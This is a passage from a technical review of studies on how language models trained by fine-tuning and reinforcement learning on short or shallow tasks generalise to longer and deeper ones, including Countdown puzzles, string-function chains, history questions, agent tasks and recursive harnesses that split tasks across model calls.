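| Correct attempts after training | 100 | 86 | 46 | 17 |
| Puzzles solved at least once | 100 | 98 | 75 | 45 |
| Puzzles solved every time | 99 | 61 | 15 | 2 |

The model clearly learned something that works on larger puzzles. Luck over 32 attempts cannot explain the 75%, since the untrained model solved only 8% of five-number puzzles at least once. But the trained model was unreliable, and with six numbers it almost never solved a puzzle on every attempt.

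Solutions with more numbers are not always deeper. A solution with five or six numbers can have a depth of three, which some of the four-number training puzzles already had. The models were also most reliable on balanced five-number patterns, which have this depth. The results are therefore better evidence that the models can handle greater length than that they can handle greater depth.

### Unseen tree shapes

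In another experiment, Park and colleagues removed the pattern A ÷ B + C from training, along with 14 four-number patterns that contain it or reduce to it after one operation. They trained the smallest model on the rest and collected 1,024 answers to each test puzzle. On puzzles built from A ÷ B + C, the share of answers that used this pattern correctly rose from about 1% before training to 55% after.

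The share varied much more among the four-number patterns. It was 70% for A ÷ B + C ÷ D and 64% for A × B + C ÷ D, both balanced, but 13% for A ÷ B + C + D and below 5% for six of the others. These figures understate overall success because they leave out answers that solved a puzzle in some other way. Still, the model recombined familiar operations much better in some shapes than in others.

The shapes were new only to the reinforcement-learning stage. Before that stage, the model had often written A ÷ B + C, but seldom for a puzzle that this pattern would solve. So training may have taught the model when to use a pattern it already knew.

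With some selections of training puzzles, the smallest model learned only to collect the small reward for a correctly formatted answer. This happened in three runs with only three-number puzzles and in three more without the hardest right-heavy patterns. All three runs with only four-number puzzles succeeded.

### Why balanced trees come first

During training, the models mastered balanced four-number patterns before one-sided ones. Balanced patterns have a higher pending load, so load was probably not the main obstacle. In a balanced pattern, splitting 14 into 7 × 2 leaves two puzzles that each take one operation (1 + 6 = 7 and 5 − 3 = 2). In a one-sided pattern, a solver that starts with 7 ÷ (...) still has to make one half from 1, 4 and 8, which takes two operations that depend on each other.

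Right-heavy patterns were often the hardest. A model writes from left to right, so in 2 × 9 ÷ 3 + 8 it can calculate that the first part equals 6 before choosing to add 8. In 7 ÷ (1 − 4 ÷ 8), it has to choose division before writing the divisor that makes that choice useful. Park and colleagues call this the lookahead bottleneck. To test it, they trained a model to write each operator before both of its inputs, as in div(7, sub(1, div(4, 8))), so that left-heavy patterns required the same early choice. The difference between left-heavy and right-heavy patterns mostly disappeared, while balanced patterns remained easier.

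The bottleneck was much weaker in the larger models. When the smallest model answered with a pattern whose last operation was division, it was right 88% of the time for balanced patterns, 77% for left-heavy ones and 61% for right-heavy ones. For the largest model, the figures were 91%, 83% and 80%. When the last operation was subtraction, the largest model did slightly better on right-heavy patterns than on left-heavy ones.

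The order in which a model masters patterns also depends on the training method. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on correct expressions without any reasoning, it mastered right-heavy four-number patterns first and balanced ones last. This was a single run with a lower standard for mastery. The order may have reversed because fine-tuning supplies solutions of every shape, whereas reinforcement learning rewards only those the model finds itself, and balanced ones may be easier to find.

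### Why one study finds failure and the other transfer

Tong and colleagues conclude that models fail on longer problems, while Park and colleagues conclude that they succeed, even though the model Tong and colleagues tested scored higher. It was right on 77% of routes up to one and a half times as long as any in training. Park and colleagues' largest Countdown model was right in 46% of its attempts at puzzles with just one more operation than any in training. Tong and colleagues compared their result with near-perfect accuracy on short routes, and Park and colleagues compared theirs with an untrained model that solved almost nothing. The number of possible solutions also grows quickly in Countdown, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable measures of extrapolation.

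The models also differed in their earlier training. The route model had no training on shortest routes before fine-tuning, so its training included none longer than 20 moves. Qwen2.5 had been trained on a vast amount of general text, which almost certainly included arithmetic expressions with more than four numbers.

Qwen2.5 could also write out its reasoning, which let it try an expression, calculate the result and try another. One calculation is enough to check a Countdown answer, but following a route to its end does not show whether a shorter one exists. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model to answer directly, it solved 82% of four-number puzzles at least once in 32 attempts, but only 33% of five-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning with written reasoning, the figures were 94% and 68%. Both the training method and the use of reasoning changed, so the comparison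 cannot show which one helped. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) gives some separate evidence that written reasoning helps. In its tests on small grid maps, writing out intermediate steps greatly improved accuracy, though longer routes remained difficult.

How far the tests went beyond training may matter most. Countdown puzzles went from three operations to four or five, while routes went from 20 moves to as many as 40. Every longer route was also a deeper chain, but a larger Countdown puzzle could have a solution no deeper than those in training. Both results would make sense if models generalize more easily to extra operations than to longer chains. Researchers could test this by comparing six-number puzzles that have a solution of depth three with those whose solutions are all deeper.

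## What training on short and shallow tasks achieves

The Countdown and route experiments differed in too many ways to show what makes training carry over to harder problems. Other researchers have varied one feature of the training at a time. They usually start with a model that can already carry out each operation, train it on tasks up to a stated depth by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and test it at each greater depth. They give copies of the same model different training, such as single operations for one copy and pairs of operations for another. Any difference between the copies then comes from that training, even if the model's pretraining data is unknown.

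### Invented string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tiheass" into "tiheas". Another moves a chosen number of letters from the front to the back, so moving three letters turns "tiheas" into "eastih". Most of the tasks are chains of such functions, so two nested functions give a depth of two.

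Yuan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In the first stage, they gave it the code of a single function and an input string, and it worked out the result. They kept the correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these prompts and solutions, so that it had to learn to recall what a function such as func_16 does when given only its name. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers is called rejection fine-tuning.

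In the second stage, copies of the model were trained on one group of functions and tested on the other. The table gives the approximate percentage of correct answers.

| Second stage of training | 1 function | 2 functions | 3 functions | 4 functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | 90 | under 25 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | – | 64 | 27 | 15 |
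| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | – | 15 | under 3 | – |

Training on single functions barely helped the model with chains of three or more. *OMEGA* (2025) had reported a similar result for mathematics, where reinforcement learning on two separate skills rarely helped with problems that needed both. Training on pairs of functions helped with longer chains, but only when it used reinforcement learning. That training also helped with Countdown puzzles if the model had already learned the basics of Countdown by imitation.

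On five-function tasks, a model trained with reinforcement learning on single functions and pairs led the model from the first stage by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. This counts against the common objection that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. If that were so, the model from the first stage should have caught up with many attempts.

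Success beyond depth two is still well below what independent errors would predict. A score of 64% on pairs implies 80% accuracy per function, which would give 51% on three functions and 41% on four. Longer strings may explain part of the shortfall. One function appends a reversed copy of the string and another puts four bracket characters around every letter, so together they turn 10 letters into 100 characters. The model then has much more text to process when it applies a later function, regardless of how well it handles nesting.

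Yuan and colleagues also had another model classify the errors on three-function tasks. The first-stage model ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers, often describing one function and leaving out the rest. After reinforcement learning on pairs, this error disappeared, and most remaining mistakes were in applying a single function. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model acquired a new skill, but reinforcement learning may partly have undone a habit that the first stage created. Llama had certainly seen nested function calls in ordinary code before the first stage trained it on about 116,000 solutions with one function each.

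### Training only on three functions

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, used 24 of the same functions but never trained the model on one by itself. They fine-tuned it on worked solutions with three functions, applied reinforcement learning to three-function tasks, and tested it on new combinations of one to eight functions. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy over fine-tuning alone by an average of 40 percentage points, and by 44 points on single functions.

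Kong and colleagues gave copies of one fine-tuned model 300 steps of reinforcement learning on different tasks to find out which training mattered. On new tasks with four functions, the fine-tuned model scored 4.8% before this training, 14.8% after training on single functions, and 42.6% after training on three-function tasks.

Kong and colleagues also removed eight functions from the reinforcement-learning data. Adding them back on their own did little for deeper tasks that used them, but adding them back in combination with other functions recovered most of the lost performance. The same was true of what they call routing, the rule that determines which earlier results a function receives.

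Their explanation is that worked solutions show each function in the same few surroundings, so a model can imitate the whole solution without separating its parts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces varied attempts and is rewarded for those in which a function works in a new place. This can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally.

This study defines "depth" as the number of functions in a task, which can be larger than the number of nested levels. In f7(f11(x), f3(x)), for example, f11 and f3 each act on the original string and f7 combines their results, so the task has three functions but only two levels. Some of the four-function tests may therefore have been no more deeply nested than the chains in training.

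### Dates of historical events

*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker transfer. Its questions combine facts about historical events. In one, the model must put the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing, the invention of the telephone and the end of the First World War in chronological order. In others, it must identify which events came after a given event or between two others.

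Yu and colleagues counted a question only if the model knew every fact in it, under several wordings, and answered every sub-question correctly. They did this to avoid counting errors that came only from not knowing a fact, such as a date. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on questions with different numbers of facts. The table gives the percentage of counted questions that the model still got wrong.

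| Facts per question in training | 2 facts | 4 facts | 6 facts | 8 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.0 | 69.8 | 78.9 | 81.1 |
| 2 and 4 | 4.2 | 24.5 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
| 2, 4 and 6 | 4.0 | 24.1 | 52.4 | 76.9 |
| 2, 4 and 6, with more training | 0.0 | 8.5 | 27.9 | 71.9 |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8, with more training | 0.0 | 7.8 | 20.6 | 36.0 |

Training on questions with up to four facts helped with six-fact questions, but training on up to six facts barely helped with eight. The untrained model's failure rate on eight-fact questions was four to nine points higher than the rates in the third and fourth rows, but only 37 of those questions counted for the untrained model, so the difference could be due to chance. Including eight-fact questions in training halved the failure rate, which is too large a change to attribute to chance. Yu and colleagues conclude that the limit depends on which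 depths occur in training and not on the model's architecture.

The drop to 36% may overstate what the model learned. The four training sets had 120, 210, 210 and 300 questions. Counting only questions with an even number of facts, the benchmark has exactly 120 with two or four facts, 210 with up to six and 300 with up to eight. If these were the same questions, the model could have remembered some of the answers.

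Using eight facts instead of four also makes the task longer but hardly deeper, because the model can recall the dates in any order and compare each candidate event with the Magna Carta independently of the others.

The prompt also limited the models to only one to four sentences of reasoning. When Yu and colleagues let a different model, Qwen3-8B, reason at length, its failure rate no longer rose steeply with the number of facts. It was 29% with four facts, 19% with six and 23% with eight. Without the extra reasoning, it rose from 57% to 92%. Few questions counted toward the rates at the higher numbers of facts.

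### Why the conclusions differ

Yuan and colleagues report that composition generalises and Yu and colleagues report that it collapses, but their scores are closer than those conclusions suggest. After training on up to six facts, Qwen answered 23–28% of the eight-fact questions correctly. Llama, after training on two functions, solved 15% of tasks with four. The starting scores differ most, at 19% for the history questions and close to zero for the string functions. Reaching 28% is therefore a small gain on the history questions but would be a large one on the string functions.

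Model size doesn't explain the difference, since one model had 7 billion parameters and the other 8 billion. The training method is a more plausible cause. Yu and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. They acknowledge that training the whole network might transfer better. Doubling the adapter's size and the number of passes over the data lowered the failure rate by 24 points with six facts, but by only five points with eight.

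Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, trained all the weights of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, and still found that transfer was mostly limited to the depths seen in training. Their models saw examples of coloured grids before and after a change, and had to use a library of 119 operations to write a program that made the change. A task counted as solved if any of 64 programs worked.

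| Operations in the test task | Fine-tuned without three-operation examples | With 250 of them | With 500 of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 20.4% | 24.4% | 28.2% |
| Three | 1.0% | 9.2% | 10.6% |
| Four | 1.4% | 3.0% | 2.4% |

Training on examples with three operations improved results on tasks with two and three operations, but barely on tasks with four. Reinforcement learning did not improve results on tasks with three or four operations. Weak transfer can therefore occur without adapters and in models that are not small.

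Whether the prompt specifies the operations probably matters more. In the string tasks, it states which functions to apply and in what order, so a model that has learned to work from the inside outwards can follow the same procedure at any depth. Ma and Anand's models had to discover the operations, and each added operation multiplies the number of possible programs. The same search problem made larger Countdown puzzles hard.

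The history questions need no such search, but the training on them was much smaller. Yuan and colleagues used 50,000 problems in the second stage and allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens, while Yu and colleagues used at most 300 problems and allowed up to 512 tokens. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time. Training the string model on 210 problems with four sentences of reasoning would show how much of the difference in results comes from these conditions.

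### Practising operations separately

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Yu He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares separate and combined practice more broadly. (Zhiyuan He, of the Boolean grid, is a different researcher.) Its tasks involve data structures, such as lists and search trees, which programs use to store information. A single-operation task might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might also ask it to delete the item at position 0 and then insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

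One copy of Qwen3-4B was trained on single operations and another on sequences of operations, for the same number of training steps. Both were trained at lengths of 5 to 10 and tested at lengths up to 30. Length is the size of the starting list or tree for single operations, and the number of operations for sequences.

Training on single operations improved performance on those but did little for sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The difference was small when the model only had to repeat insertions, and larger when it had to alternate between insertions and deletions. It was largest for segment trees, in which the model builds separate branches and later merges them. All the models were nearly perfect on single segment-tree operations. On larger trees, the copy trained only on single operations fell to almost zero, while the copy trained on sequences did much better but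 also declined steeply.

The comparison slightly favours practice on sequences, because each sequence contains several operations and both copies were trained for the same number of steps. But the two copies were about equally good at single operations when insertions and deletions alternated, so extra practice on single operations is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference.

He and colleagues explain the result with an upper limit on the chance of failing a combined task:

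chance of failure ≤ C × error rate on single operations

C measures how poorly the single-operation practice covers the situations that arise in combined tasks. If practice covers them in the right proportions, C equals the number of operations, so a task of ten operations, each with a 1% error rate, fails at most 10% of the time. But suppose one situation, such as deleting from a lopsided tree, makes up a tenth of the operations in combined tasks and only a hundredth of those in practice. C is then at least 100, and the limit on the failure rate rises to 100%, which guarantees nothing. The model could get that situation wrong every time and still have an error rate of only 1% during practice.

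Training on combined tasks can also improve performance on single operations. If a mistake in the first operation ruins the answer, a model that succeeds on combined tasks must usually get first operations right. Kong and colleagues also found that training on three-function tasks improved performance on single functions.

Supervised fine-tuning on sequences, using correct solutions generated by a program, worked well at the trained lengths, but performance fell sharply on longer sequences. It fell less with reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues found a similar contrast on questions no deeper than those used in training. Both methods were trained on the same two-fact and four-fact questions. The failure rate on four-fact questions was 24.5% with reinforcement learning and 76.9% with imitation of worked reasoning, which was slightly worse than with no training.

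Reinforcement learning gave no advantage on the shortest-route task, so these results do not show that it is better in every setting. Llama, Qwen and other pretrained models may also have already been trained on similar combinations. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this uncertainty by pretraining a model only on known chains of symbol-rewriting rules. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. With rejection fine-tuning, performance improved at first and then levelled off.

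He and colleagues also ran a pilot study on tool calls, using the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. A model trained on requests that need one call did poorly on requests that need several, while a model trained on requests that need several did well on both. But the calls in these requests are independent, like the four weather forecasts, so the study provides little evidence about passing results between calls. The first model may have just learned to stop after one call.

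### Longer action sequences for agents

For agents that act over many turns, training itself can also fail on long tasks. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks with identical rules and reasoning that differ only in how many actions they need. According to labindex's *horizon length*, an online summary of the paper, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B, and the tasks included Sudoku puzzles whose length depended on the number of empty cells. Longer action sequences alone made reinforcement learning severely unstable.

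Kim and colleagues give two reasons. One is that the agent rarely succeeds. If it gets 60% of moves right, it completes about one in 13 puzzles that need five moves, but only about one in 2,100 that need 15. When every attempt fails, the agent has nothing to learn from, as probably happened with the simple reward on DepthBench. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) examined this on Sudoku by making small changes to a model's weights and recording the reward. As the puzzles grew from 5 to 15 moves, the reward fell sharply and varied less between changes, which left less information about how to improve.

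The other reason is credit assignment, the problem of identifying which actions led to success. An agent may make nine good moves and fail because of the tenth, and training then discourages all ten. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) explains that the same early action can receive very different scores depending on what happens later, and this variation can grow exponentially with the number of turns.

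Kim and colleagues stabilised training by reducing the number of decisions. They divided some tasks into subgoals, and in others they gave the agent macro actions, which each combine several ordinary actions. For example, an agent with a macro action that fills five cells could finish a 15-cell puzzle in three turns. This improved results on Sudoku, on the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and on web navigation. Agents trained with the shorter sequences also did better on longer versions of the tasks, without further training.

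A macro action reduces the number of turns but does not necessarily make the task itself shorter. If the agent still has to work out all five values, it must do the same number of operations, with the same dependencies between them. The transfer therefore shows that agents can continue for more turns than they practised, using the same rules, but not that they can handle deeper nesting.

Even that kind of transfer is not guaranteed. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B was fine-tuned on four-step workflows. It then completed all of the four-step tasks, 25% of the eight-step tasks and none of the 16-step tasks.

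Those failures arose partly because the steps beyond the agent's training length were individually harder for it, and not only because of early mistakes. Even when given the correct earlier actions, the agent chose the right action after the fourth step only 69% of the time in eight-step tasks and 50% of the time in 16-step tasks. If the first four steps were always right and later errors were independent, these rates would give 22% success on eight-step tasks and almost none on 16-step tasks, close to what the agent achieved. The study does not separate the effect of depth from that of the growing amount of material the agent had to keep track of.

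### What the training data needs to contain

In all the comparisons of separate and combined practice, models needed some practice with combined tasks. They needed it early enough to solve such tasks occasionally during reinforcement learning, which otherwise has nothing to reward. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five small algebra problems worked well if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, and not at all if it had included only single problems. The paper notes that this seems to conflict with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions after fine-tuning on single ones. The results probably differ because Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with pairs, which their model could already solve sometimes.

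Training can also start with short tasks and gradually lengthen them. *h1* (2025) joins existing short problems into chains and lengthens the chains during training. It proves, in a simplified mathematical model, that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with length when training starts at full length, and that starting short avoids this. Lengthening may still need care, since labindex reports that Kim and colleagues' training eventually collapsed when they artificially lengthened the action sequences again.

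The fine-tuning examples should cover every operation, even if they cannot cover every combination. Kong and colleagues left four functions out of fine-tuning but included them in reinforcement learning. Compared with leaving nothing out, this barely changed accuracy on familiar three-function combinations (96% instead of 98%) but lowered accuracy on new ones from 55% to 36%. Reinforcement learning helped most when it used combinations that had not appeared in fine-tuning.

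A training example that combines operations is of little use if the model can solve it without combining anything. For example, flipping a grid horizontally and then vertically gives the same result as a single half-turn. Ma and Anand removed such examples and chose the sample grids so that no shorter program would fit them. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting examples solved 18.3% of new two-operation tasks, compared with 0.6% for a model trained on examples that had a shortcut. When they kept the number of examples at 100 and raised the share with shortcuts from 16% to 77%, the success rate fell from 14.7% to 3.6%.

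Scores usually fell steeply within one or two levels beyond the trained depth, so these studies give no reason to expect reliable performance far beyond it. The most dependable remedy was to add tasks of the missing depth to the training data, which for a developer means training on tasks at least as deep as the ones an agent will face.

However, longer training examples are not always better. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), agents trained on the shortest records of terminal work tended to give up early, while those trained on the longest kept working after they had a good solution and sometimes broke it. On one text-editing task, the agent trained on the longest records succeeded in three of eight attempts and averaged 23 turns. An agent trained on records half as long succeeded in five of eight and averaged 13 turns.

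## Dividing a nested task among several model calls

Developers can train a model on deeper tasks, or they can have the harness divide a deep task into subtasks no deeper than those the model already handles. The harness gives each subtask to a fresh model call, whose context holds little besides that subtask, and passes only the result to the call that needs it. The million-move Tower of Hanoi solution worked this way, with a separate call for every move. Experiments with this approach differ mainly in whether a program or the model divides the task.

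### A depth-8 task, one level per call

Here is a chain of eight small functions:

- lamp(x) = x + 2
- door(x) = lamp(x) + 3
- bell(x) = door(x) + 1
- coat(x) = bell(x) + 2
- fork(x) = coat(x) + 1
- rope(x) = fork(x) + 3
- sock(x) = rope(x) + 2
- vase(x) = sock(x) + 1

Suppose the task is to find the value of vase(4). A model that answers in one call has to follow the definitions from vase down to lamp and then do eight additions, each using the previous result.

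To solve the task one level per call, a program starts with the innermost function. The first call evaluates lamp(4) and returns 6. The program then replaces the definition of lamp with "lamp(4) = 6" and makes a fresh call to evaluate door(4), which returns 9. The next five calls return 10, 12, 13, 16 and 18, and the eighth returns the answer, 19.

The whole task still has a length and depth of eight, and the calls still have to run in order, but each call has a depth of only one. In a task with branches, the program could also store the result of one branch while other calls worked on the next, so the harness, rather than the model, would keep track of pending results.

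Errors still accumulate. If the third call returned 11 instead of 10, the final answer would be 20 even if every later call were right. If errors were independent and each call were 98% accurate, the system would answer 85% of such questions correctly.

### Nested function calls in open models

Zhang and colleagues tested eleven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on questions of this kind. Every prompt had the same number of lines, whatever the depth of the chain, and included two functions that the chain did not use. The models could write at most eight tokens, too few to write out their reasoning.

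In a single call, the models answered 88–100% of questions correctly at depth 1, at most 52% at depth 4 and at most 15% at depth 8. When each call handled only one level, the accuracy of eight of the models at depth 8 rose from 1–15% to 43–99%. Those scores imply an accuracy of about 90% to 99.9% per call. Mistral-Small-24B still answered 70% of questions correctly at depth 24.

The other three models, all versions of OLMo-2, reached 4–6% at depth 8. With one level per call, they got 37–59% of two-function questions right, although they could nearly always evaluate a single function. Their second calls must therefore have been right at most about two-thirds of the time. Unlike the first call, the second has to use a returned value, so these models probably had trouble with that.

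Using fewer, deeper calls was worse. Four models could handle two or three levels in one call at least 80% of the time. When the program gave them calls of that depth, a depth-8 chain took only three or four calls, but the models answered 24–51% of the questions correctly. Making fewer calls did not make up for an error rate of up to one in five per call.

The program chose every split by reading which function used which, so the models never had to work out the order of the steps. Listing the chain in order in the prompt for a single call changed average accuracy by at most nine percentage points, so the models' main difficulty was probably carrying a result through several additions without writing anything down. A model that can write out its steps might solve the same chains in one call, but the experiment did not test this.

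### Training depth and number of layers

The training depth of those eleven models is unknown, so Zhang and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on their nested plans. In a plan, an opening bracket starts a subgoal of one of eight types, and a later bracket closes it. The model has to name the subgoal's type at every closing bracket, so it must keep track of all open subgoals.

The models had two to twelve layers, and each trained on plans with a maximum depth of 2, 4, 6 or 8. The table shows the greatest depth they could then solve at least half the time in one call. It covers the 114 of 120 training runs whose model designs reliably learned the depths they trained on.

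| Greatest depth in training | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest depth solved in one call | 2 | 4–5 | 6–9 | 9–12 |

Models trained on deeper nesting could solve deeper nesting, and the number of layers had no systematic effect. Even two-layer models trained to depth 8 could handle nine levels or more. This is strong evidence against the idea that each layer resolves one level of nesting, although the number of layers might still set a limit at greater depths.

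A program again split the deeper plans. If subgoal a contains b, b contains c, and c contains d, the program can use three calls of depth 2: one for a and b, one for b and c, and one for c and d. On plans deeper than a model could handle alone, a single call solved at most 4%, while splitting gave an average success rate of at least 98.7%. Some of these plans were 40 levels deep. Models trained to depth 2 needed about 21 calls per plan, and those trained to depth 8 needed four or five.

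The program used only the nesting structure, not the answers. But it kept track of the nesting, which the single-call models failed to do on deeper plans. The high scores show that the models could reliably repeat a familiar step while the program handled the depth for them.

### He's locate-and-replace loop

Zhiyuan He, whose tests varied the length and depth of Boolean expressions, trained a model to do part of the splitting. A small network, the locator, marks where a piece of the expression is ready to solve, and the program cuts the text at those marks. A second network, the replacer, replaces the solvable piece in each segment with its value and copies the rest. The program then joins the segments and repeats the process.

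Take the expression ((1 AND 0) OR 1) AND (0 OR 1), written here with brackets although He's networks read postfix notation. The loop shortens it in three passes:

1. The locator marks 1 AND 0 and 0 OR 1, and the replacer turns the expression into (0 OR 1) AND 1.
2. The locator marks 0 OR 1, which leaves 1 AND 1.
3. The replacer turns this into 1, the answer.

Each pass removes one level, so the number of passes equals the depth. The networks were trained on expressions at most five levels deep and tested up to depth 12. At depth 12, the loop got 66.7% of Boolean expressions right, and a network that answered in one pass got 51.8%. If each system guessed whenever it couldn't solve an expression, the loop solved about 33% and the single network about 4%. On nested arithmetic, where guessing hardly helps, the single network's accuracy was close to 0% by depth 8, while the loop's fell much more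 slowly.

Looping alone was not enough. When He removed the locating and replacing stages but kept the loop, accuracy fell to zero by depth 8. He attributes this to errors accumulating from one pass to the next.

Solving the innermost pieces first was a human design choice, and the locator learned to find those pieces. The locator and replacer also learned from examples of single steps, while the network they were compared with learned from final answers. Some of the loop's advantage may come from this more detailed training.

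### What a solver cannot see

Researchers first argued for separate contexts because each one could be shorter than the full solution. In *Recursion of Thought*, Lee and Kim (2023) trained models to write special tokens that open a new context for a subproblem. The models could then solve problems whose full solutions ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved that every computable problem can be divided recursively so that each subtask needs exponentially less text in view than a single continuous solution. No method that summarises one continuous text can match this reduction.

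*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* argues that giving each subtask its own context also changes what a model learns. Suppose that in every training example, a number returned by some inner step happens to equal the final answer. A model that reads the whole written solution, or trace, can score perfectly by copying that number, but it then fails when the two differ. A model that sees only its current subtask cannot learn this shortcut, because the number is not in its context.

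The paper also gives a proof, which assumes that a learner picks the shortest rule that fits its training data. If the rule learned from whole traces is shorter than any rule that fits while reading only the current subtask, its answer to some familiar subtask must change with the surrounding text. Otherwise, the same rule would work on the subtask alone, which contradicts the premise that every such rule is longer.

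To test the argument, the researchers trained two copies of a six-layer network on nested expressions whose answers are single digits. One copy read the whole trace, and the other read only the current subtask. Both learned from the same solutions, in which special tokens marked where each subtask began and ended. On new expressions like those in training, the copy that read only the current subtask needed fewer examples, but the other caught up. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on longer traces. Trace lengths are given relative to the training limit of 595 tokens.

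| Trace length | Up to 1× | 1–1.25× | 1.25–1.5× | 1.5–2× | 3–5× | Over 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace visible | 99.6–100 | 79.0 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| Only the subtask visible | 99.6–100 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 76.4 |

On deeper expressions, the copy that read whole traces declined steadily, and the other stayed accurate.

The researchers then planted six misleading cues in the training data, such as an inner result that always equalled the answer. In each case, the whole-trace copy got at least 99.7% of familiar examples right. When the cue no longer matched the answer, it got 0.3–14.7% right, and 70–99% of its answers followed the cue. The subtask-only copy still got at least 86% right.

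So a network will rely on a misleading cue if the cue fits its training data perfectly. This doesn't show that cues caused the failures on longer traces, where nobody had planted any. The whole-trace copy also had to read longer text than it had ever seen, while most of the subtasks stayed the usual size. Using separate contexts removes both possible causes, misleading cues and unfamiliar length, so the length experiment can't show which one was responsible.

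The proof that a subtask-only rule stays correct also covers only subtasks that occurred in training. And a narrow context can leave out information the solver needs. If an agent delegates "find the hotel's address" without passing on the hotel's name from Ben's calendar, the new call can't recover the name.

### Training on short tasks in four set-ups

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied pretrained models that divide tasks themselves. (This is a different Zhang from the one who led the nested-plan experiments.) They trained the models with reinforcement learning on short tasks and tested them on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The longer versions have more text to process, but not necessarily more dependent steps.

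They compared four set-ups:

- **Base model:** the whole text is in the prompt, and the model answers directly.
- **Pi:** a harness for coding agents. The text is in a file, which the model searches with terminal commands. It can also ask helper agents to do subtasks.
- **Code only:** the text is a variable in a Python session. The model writes code to process it but cannot start other model calls.
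- **Recursive Language Model (RLM):** the model works in the same kind of Python session, but its code can also send pieces of the text to fresh model calls and use their answers.

All four used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from 2025. In the RLM, training changed the main call's behavior but did not directly reward the calls it started. The table gives scores out of 100 on the longer tasks, before and after training on a mixture of the short ones.

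| Task | Times longer | Base model | Pi | Code only | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 | 64 | 0 → 1 | 13 → 33 | 0 → 56 | 2 → 88 |
| GraphWalks | 2–8 | 8 → 8 | 17 → 12 | 14 → 84 | 30 → 98 |
| LongBench-Pro | 8 | 30 → 37 | 29 → 20 | 11 → 28 | 26 → 40 |
| OOLONG | 8 | 32 → 32 | 20 → 20 | 14 → 0 | 32 → 60 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 4 | 24 → 28 | 0 → 1 | 10 → 34 | 18 → 75 |
| Ada-LEval | 16 | 28 → 36 | 6 → 10 | 16 → 32 | 24 → 46 |

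Before training, the RLM averaged 22 and the base model 20, so the harness alone made almost no difference. Training without a harness raised the base model's average only to 24, while training with the RLM raised the RLM's average to 68. Each test set had only 20 to 115 questions, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

The code-only set-up did well on GraphWalks, where the agent has to find either the points in a network that lie a given number of links from a starting point or the points that link directly to a given one. A short program can do either for a network of any size. The code-only set-up scored zero on OOLONG, where the agent has to judge the meaning of many short entries and then count them. The RLM could write a program that sent the entries to other model calls in batches, and the same program worked on a longer list.

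Being able to delegate was not enough, since Pi could delegate and its average rose only from 14 to 16. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab found that it had learned habits suited to short files, such as reading a fixed portion or writing out long lists by hand. Strict limits on Pi's turns and on how much it could read at once may also have lowered its scores.

#### Familiar steps in an unfamiliar task

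Their explanation is that the RLM keeps long tasks "locally in-distribution", meaning that every call gets an input of a kind the model can already handle, even though the task as a whole is new. As evidence, they show that the main call wrote similar code on short and long tasks, and that in OOLONG the smaller calls were about equally accurate on both.

The paper uses "in-distribution" loosely, to mean that the model can respond to an input reasonably, whether or not anything like it occurred in training. Saying that every call was in-distribution is therefore close to saying that every call worked. The similarity of the code is a more independent form of evidence, but Pi also repeated its earlier behaviour on some long tasks and still failed.

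Most of the evidence also concerns flat tasks, where the parts can be done independently. Classifying eight times as many entries adds operations but, except in the final count, doesn't lengthen the chain of steps that depend on one another. The results show that a model can learn a way of dividing a task that works on longer tasks, but they are weaker evidence about more deeply nested ones.

The learned behaviour transferred poorly to tasks that had to be divided differently. On eight harder benchmarks, training on the short tasks raised the RLM's average from 15 to 22, about what the base model scored without any harness. For a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, the average rose only from 46.1 to 48.5.

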